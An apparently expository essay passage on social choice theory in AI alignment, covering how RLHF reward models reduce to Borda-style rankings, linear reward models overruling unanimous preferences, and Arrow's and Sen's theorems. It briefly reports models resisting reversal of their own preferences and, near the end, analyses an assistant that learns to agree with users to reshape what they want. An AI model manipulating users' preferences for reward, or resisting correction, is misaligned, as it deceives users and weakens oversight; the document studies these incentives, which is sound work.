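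This weakens the argument that a model is owed a vote because it wants something. A group can still count the model's choices as votes, since a voting rule requires only ballots.

### A new version of the same member

Shulman and Bostrom observe that an owner could delete a digital mind and immediately replace it with the newest edition. Suppose the committee's AI member is a language model, and its developer replaces it with a new version that ranks A above B instead of B above A. Either one member's preferences have changed, or one member has left and another has joined.

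The change in ranking can be large. When Chawla and colleagues compared Gemma 3 12B with the newer Gemma 4 31B on the runaway-car dilemmas, the correlation between their overall rankings was 0.06, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The newer model is also much bigger, so we can't attribute the difference to the version change alone. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have more similar preferences. If that continues, upgrades may matter less, but models from different developers may also vote almost like copies.

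When a new version of an AI system replaces an old one, an anonymous rule with a fixed number of members gives the same result whether the successor counts as the same member or a new one, because either way one ballot replaces another. The results differ when a procedure takes members' histories into account. In the machine that Critch described, an owner whose forecasts come true gains weight. If an AI system were an owner and had earned a weight of 81 to 1, its successor would inherit that advantage only if it counted as the same member. The same question arises over whether the successor is bound by a promise that the old version made in exchange for a concession.

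There is some reason to treat the replacement as a change of membership. People who change their minds usually endorse their new view, at least for a time. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to rank futures in which the models' own preferences had reversed. Larger models were less willing to accept reversals of their strongest preferences, though this doesn't show that they would resist a change. So the outgoing version might well rank its replacement low, if its answers to such questions are meaningful.

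A stronger reason to count a new version as a new member is that somebody else decides on the replacement. Suppose one developer supplies three of a committee's seven members. If each new version counts as the old member with a new opinion, the developer can change three votes without persuading anyone, and the committee gets no chance to object. Treating the new versions as new members lets the committee apply whatever admission rules it has. Because this argument is about control, it would hold even if the two versions were, in some deeper sense, the same individual. But fixing a minor fault hardly calls for a new admission, and there is no accepted test for how much a model must change before it becomes a different member.

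## AI systems trained on many people's preferences

Developers often train AI systems on the preferences of many people who disagree. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. The developer uses their choices to fit a reward model, which gives every response a score, and then trains the language model to produce responses with high scores. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that when people's values differ, fitting these scores amounts to aggregating preferences, even if the developer thinks of it as statistical estimation.

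### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the scores *r*(*a*) and *r*(*b*) of two responses into a probability that a person prefers *a* to *b*:

P(*a* beats *b*) = *s*(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)), where *s*(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)).

This *s* is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent and a lead of 2 gives 88 per cent. The developer chooses the scores that make people's actual choices most likely.

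To see what ranking this produces, let *p*(*a*, *b*) be the share of people who prefer *a* to *b*, and suppose that people compare every pair equally often. The logarithm of the likelihood is then proportional to the sum, over all pairs, of

*p*(*a*, *b*) ln *s*(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)) + *p*(*b*, *a*) ln *s*(*r*(*b*) − *r*(*a*)).

At the maximum, a small change in *r*(*a*) makes no difference, so the derivative with respect to *r*(*a*) is zero. This gives one equation for each response *a*:

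Σ *p*(*a*, *b*) = Σ *s*(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)), summed over all other responses *b*.

The left side is *a*'s Borda points divided by the number of people, because *a* gets a point each time someone prefers it to another response. The right side is the same quantity according to the model. If *a* has a higher score than *c*, then under the model *a* is more likely than *c* to be preferred to each of the other responses, and more likely than not to be preferred to *c* itself. The right side is therefore larger for *a*, so *a* has more Borda points. If the scores are equal, so are the points. So the reward model ranks the responses in the same order as the Borda count.

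Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved this for RLHF, although Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to Ernst Zermelo's work in the 1920s. The proof assumes that data is unlimited and that each response can have any score. It also adds a small penalty for large scores, because a response that always wins would otherwise need an infinite score. The penalty adds a term to the right side of the equation that rises with *r*(*a*), so the order stays the same.

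This rule uses only comparisons, so it ignores how much is at stake for each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer to read about topics other than grants for low-income students. Training on users' comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grants less often, which helps most users slightly but hurts a few of them a great deal.

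### Rankings that depend on what people were shown

Since the reward model follows the Borda count, it can reverse its ranking of two responses when people change their minds only about a third response, as in the earlier example with five members. It can also do so when nobody changes their mind. Suppose three people rank the responses A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A, as in the later rankings from that example. The table shows the fitted scores, with the lowest set at zero.

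| | Only A and B compared | All three pairs compared |
|---|---|---|
| A's score | 0.41 | 1.24 |
| B's score | 0 | 1.55 |
| C's score | – | 0 |
| Predicted share preferring A to B | 60% | 42% |

A leads when people compare only A and B. When the developer also samples C, B leads by seven Borda points to six, and the model wrongly predicts that most people prefer B to A. No scores could reproduce all the answers. Everyone prefers B to C, which requires a very large gap between their scores, but three in five people prefer A to B and three in five prefer A to C, which requires B and C to have equal scores. The fitted scores match each response's total number of wins but not the results of the individual comparisons.

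The ranking also depends on how often C appears. Halpern and colleagues show that when the developer samples some responses more often than others, the fitted ranking follows a weighted Borda count, in which a response's points depend on how often it beats a randomly drawn rival. If A and B are equally common, B ranks above A once C makes up more than a fifth of the sample.

C might be a clumsy paraphrase of B, like the deputy candidate in the earlier election. Language models produce many near-duplicates, and their number depends on how the developer generates and filters responses as well as on what people like. Ariel Procaccia, Benjamin Schiffer and Shirley Zhang showed in 2025 that reweighting the comparisons can protect the fitted scores against near-duplicates.

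Further training can magnify a small reversal. In the standard method, training ideally multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(β*r), where β controls how far the system may move from its original behaviour. If the language model was equally likely to give A or B, and β is 10, the trained model will favour A by about 58 to 1 if people compared only those two, and B by about 21 to 1 if they also compared C.

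Some developers record only which response the majority preferred in each pair. This replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win. In the example, A wins two contests and B wins one, so A stays ahead. When the majorities form a consistent ranking, the Copeland rule produces the same ranking, and sampling another response can't reverse the order of A and B unless it creates a cycle. But the developer can't tell a majority of 51 per cent from one of 99 per cent.

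Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people who know how the training works may also have a reason to lie. If two of A's three supporters claimed to prefer C to B, A would have six points, B five and C four.

### How a reward model can overrule everyone

The Borda count satisfies weak Pareto, so a reward model that can give every response its own score never contradicts a unanimous preference. However, a reward model also has to score responses that nobody has compared, so it calculates scores from features of the text. A linear reward model uses a weighted sum of these features. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that such a model can rank B above A when every person prefers A to B, even if it fits the comparisons as well as any linear model can.

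For example, suppose Ruth and Sam judge responses only by helpfulness and Tove judges them only by safety. Each person compares every pair of the four responses below. The last column gives the scores from the best linear fit, relative to B.

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20.1 | 80.1 | −0.001 |
| B | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| C | 30 | 50 | 0.51 |
| D | 50 | 30 | 0.88 |

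All three people prefer A to B because A is slightly more helpful and slightly safer. But the fitted model adds only 0.0025 to the score for each point of helpfulness and subtracts 0.016 for each point of safety, so it ranks A last.

To reflect the two-to-one votes, the model must score C about 0.5 above B, and D nearly 0.4 above C. Helpfulness rises by 10 from B to C and by 20 from C to D, which doesn't match the proportions of those gaps. Safety falls by 30 and then by 20, which matches them almost exactly. The model therefore fits the data best by scoring responses higher for being less safe. The comparison of A with B could correct this, but the two responses are so similar that ranking them in the wrong order barely worsens the fit.

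The mistake becomes larger when the model scores new responses. Everyone would prefer a response with 25 points for helpfulness and 95 for safety over B, but the model would score it 0.23 lower than B.

Ge and colleagues use six responses and assume that each person's ranking comes from a linear formula. The failure therefore occurs even when a linear model could represent each person's preferences. It occurs for a wide class of loss functions (measures of how badly the scores fit), including the one for the Bradley–Terry model. Using only the majority's preference in each pair doesn't prevent it. Sometimes no linear model can produce the majority ranking, so the model has to reverse the majority's preference on some pair. The same majorities can arise when everyone agrees on that pair, and the model then reverses a unanimous preference.

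The proposed rule builds the ranking from the top. For each place, it considers only responses for which some linear model can produce the ranking so far while respecting every unanimous preference. Among these, it picks the one that beats the most other responses by majority vote. A ranking that meets both conditions always exists, because each person's own ranking is linear and includes every unanimous preference. The rule satisfies weak Pareto, and it matches the majority ranking whenever one exists and a linear model can produce it.

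### Larger models and more balanced data

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) show in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that a more flexible reward model can still violate unanimous preferences. They treat written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, as the voters. Each voter still ranks responses by a linear formula, but the reward model can be more complicated. Developers who train systems on principles use only a few, so unanimity is more common than among thousands of people.

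In their first theorem, the reward model can be any polynomial up to a fixed degree *k*. They construct a case with two features, three voters and *k*(*k* + 1) + 2 responses in which the best-fitting polynomial contradicts a unanimous preference. That is four responses for a linear model and 112 for one of degree 10. They start with two responses that have identical features, and place the others so that only one polynomial of the permitted degree gives the ideal scores. That polynomial falls as either feature rises. They then make one of the identical responses slightly better on both features. The best fit hardly changes, so the improved response gets the lower score.

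Another theorem shows that the same failure can occur in neural networks with one hidden layer. For every fixed width of at least two, it can occur under some limit on the size of the network's parameters. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the result extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the kind of network behind current language models.

These theorems construct a new set of responses for each model size. For any one set of responses with different features, a polynomial of high enough degree can give every response its own score, which removes the violation among those responses. The theorems therefore show that a model of any fixed size can go against a unanimous preference on some data, but they don't show how often this happens with large reward models trained on real data.

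Changing the data works better, at least in theory. Each comparison has a direction (the mix of features by which the two responses differ) and a length (how much they differ). In the example with Ruth, Sam and Tove, whenever two responses differ a lot, the more helpful one is less safe. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a linear model respects every unanimous preference, including those about responses outside the data, if the comparisons cover all directions uniformly, they all have the same length, and at least two voters have different priorities.

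Under these conditions, how well the model fits a voter depends only on the size of its weights and the angle between its direction and the voter's. Suppose the model scores some change negatively although all the voters like it. Tilting the model's direction towards that change, while keeping the size of the weights the same, would bring it closer to every voter's direction and so improve the fit for all of them. The original model therefore can't have been the best fit.

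Uniform directions aren't enough if comparisons tend to be longer in some directions than in others. A developer can equalise the lengths with a simple calculation, but may have to reweight the comparisons or collect new ones to balance the directions. Hollender and Kraiczy report no experiments and leave open how many comparisons this would take. The number could be very large, because a reward model may use hundreds of features.

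Even ideal data doesn't make the model follow a consistent majority. If 51 per cent of the votes favour one direction and 49 per cent another, majority rule requires the model to adopt the first direction completely, and to switch as soon as the second gains a majority. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is desirable, since a developer may prefer a compromise between the two.

### The cost of imposing agreement

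Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, take the data as given and measure how far a linear model has to bend to respect unanimous and majority preferences. They give each response *c* a personal correction ε(*c*), which they call slack:

score of *c* = weighted sum of *c*'s features + ε(*c*).

In the earlier example, a very small positive correction for A would put it above B.

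A linear program finds weights and corrections that make every preferred response lead by at least a margin η, while minimizing the sum of the corrections' absolute values. If the majorities form a cycle, the method drops enough majority preferences to break it but keeps all the unanimous ones. Unlike the remedy of Ge and colleagues, it works even if people's own rankings don't come from linear formulas. It also requires solving only one linear program, while the earlier remedy may require solving a number of them that grows with the square of the number of responses.

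The total correction for *m* responses is at most η*m*²/4, rounded down to a whole number of margins. This is enough to space the responses one margin apart by corrections alone. For four responses, the corrections are 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5 margins, for a total of four. Nasipuri and colleagues also construct cases that require at least half this upper bound. They note that the total stays below a constant if the margin shrinks in proportion to 1/*m*², but this is limited reassurance because a smaller margin is a weaker requirement on the model.

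A new response has no correction, so a deployed model can use only the weights. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore add a second program that also penalises the weights in proportion to how far they fall short of the full margin on each preference. They tested both programs on data from an experiment in which groups of five people each ranked four statements written by a language model. Each trial used 500 questions, 2,000 statements and 768 features. The table gives the percentage of preferences that the weights alone reversed.

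| | Smallest correction | Correction and penalty | Linear Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous preferences | 0.65 | 0.44 | 2.24 |
| Other majority preferences | 1.91 | 1.72 | 22.71 |
| All | 1.59 | 1.39 | 17.51 |

Most of the large reduction, from 17.51 to 1.39 per cent, concerns majority rather than unanimous preferences. When Nasipuri and colleagues compressed the data to between 100 and 500 features, the ordinary Bradley–Terry model reversed fewer unanimous preferences than either new method. With 500 features, it reversed 3.34 per cent of them, compared with 5.07 per cent for the program with the penalty, though it reversed more preferences overall. A developer who cares most about unanimity may therefore not benefit from switching to a new method.

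These figures also count errors on the same rankings that the researchers used to fit the weights. They show that linear weights can come close to satisfying the conditions on known statements, but not that the weights will do so on new statements, which are most of what a reward model scores.

### Does Arrow's theorem limit alignment?

Mishra (2023) draws much broader conclusions from social choice theory in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*. He argues that Arrow's theorem implies that there is no unique voting rule for training AI systems democratically, and that a theorem of Amartya Sen's implies that "universal AI alignment using RLHF is impossible."

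Arrow's theorem leaves open whether one rule is the best of those that violate one of his conditions. Maskin's conditions, for example, single out the Borda count. A reward model with unrestricted scores avoids the impossibility as the Borda count does, by violating pairwise independence. The theorem therefore limits such systems only if pairwise independence is desirable.

Arrow's theorem implies that any training method that meets his other conditions must sometimes reverse its ranking of two responses when nobody has changed their mind about those two. Better data or a larger model can't prevent this. The failures of weak Pareto come from limits on what the reward model can express, not from the theorem.

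The Bradley–Terry model has its own "independence of irrelevant alternatives", which is easy to confuse with Arrow's. According to Stanford's course slides *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, it means that adding a third option doesn't change the ratio between the probabilities of choosing the other two. This assumption is about what people choose from different menus, whereas Arrow's condition is about how a group ranks options under different preferences. A fitted model can satisfy the Bradley–Terry assumption and still violate Arrow's condition. In the example with five people, the model's odds for A against B stay the same whether or not a user can also choose C, but the developer would have got different odds by leaving C out of the training data.

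Mishra has a better argument for openness about voting rules. In his example, 30 per cent of people rank three responses A, B, C, 45 per cent rank them B, C, A, and 25 per cent rank them C, A, B. Counting only first choices selects B, while instant-runoff voting eliminates C and selects A. Two developers could therefore consult the same people and build different systems. Mishra suggests that each developer publish its rule. Doing so would be useful whether or not Arrow's theorem applied.

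Sen's theorem states that if at least two people can each decide some private matter for themselves, no procedure that covers every profile can also respect all unanimous preferences. Suppose an assistant can show an explicit story to Ruth, to Sam or to neither of them. Ruth would most like neither to see it, but would rather read it herself than let Sam read it. Sam would most like Ruth to read it, but would rather read it himself than have neither of them read it. If Ruth decides whether she reads it, "neither" beats "Ruth". If Sam decides whether he reads it, "Sam" beats "neither". But both prefer "Ruth" to "Sam", so every option loses to another.

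The theorem says only that a conflict arises for some preferences, so Mishra is wrong to infer from it that any system trained with RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect. His example, in which two people rank three statements about a political party, contains no conflict. The ranking he derives from their rights is the same as one person's ranking, so it can't go against a preference they share.

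Ruth and Sam conflict because each has preferences about what the other reads. The Stanford slides, which draw on Sen, call these "nosy" preferences. If people cared only about their own answers, an assistant could follow each person's wishes without going against anything they all wanted. Mishra's recommendation to build systems for particular groups of users is therefore more promising than his impossibility claim suggests, though it doesn't help when the answers one user gets harm someone else.

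*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports that Vincent Conitzer and colleagues accept that people will continue to disagree. They see the task as choosing a principled way to combine diverse feedback rather than discovering a single true preference. On this view, an impossibility theorem from social choice theory helps developers see which conditions they have to trade off.

### Systems that change the preferences they serve

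All these results take people's preferences as fixed, but an AI system that talks to people every day can change what they want. Suppose six of an assistant's ten users prefer answers that challenge them and four prefer answers that agree with them. If the assistant always agrees with its users, nine of the ten might prefer agreement after a month.

| | First month | Each later month | Total over a year |
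|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users if it challenges them | 6 | 6 | 72 |
| Satisfied users if it agrees with them | 4 | 9 | 103 |

An assistant trained to satisfy as many users as possible in the current month will challenge them, but if it is trained to do so over the whole year, it will agree with them, even though most didn't want agreement at the start.

Suppose the users then vote on which kind of answer they prefer. Five users have changed their minds since the start of the year, and the majority has reversed in the same direction. The vote satisfies all four conditions for a stable group ranking. These conditions limit how a group may respond to its members' preferences, but not how those preferences form. A system can therefore change the group ranking without violating any of the conditions by changing what the members prefer.

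Training the assistant to look only one month ahead would remove this incentive, but it would also discourage some good influence. The same figures could describe a music teacher whose pupils prefer easy pieces at first and come to love difficult ones. Asking which preferences the users have doesn't settle the matter either, because challenging them is better by their original preferences, with 72 satisfied users against 48 over the year, while agreeing with them is better by their later ones. In the teacher's case, most of us would side with the later preferences.

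The Stanford slides suggest that a system should normally follow people's preferences but may override those formed under poor conditions, such as fatigue or manipulation. When it does, it should explain why and let people appeal. This gives users some protection, but it also lets whoever runs the system decide which preferences count as manipulated. That is a particular problem if the same company's system did the manipulating.

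A system can also change the group's ranking by changing who takes part. The slides describe an imaginary assistant for people who review papers for a conference. It learns mostly from those who write long reviews, so it becomes more useful to them and they use it more. Reviewers with less time find it unhelpful and stop using it, so it learns even less from them. In the slides' simple model, a 10 per cent advantage grows to 40 per cent after 15 rounds. The assistant's standards can drift towards those of the people who stayed, even if nobody changes their mind about what makes a good review.
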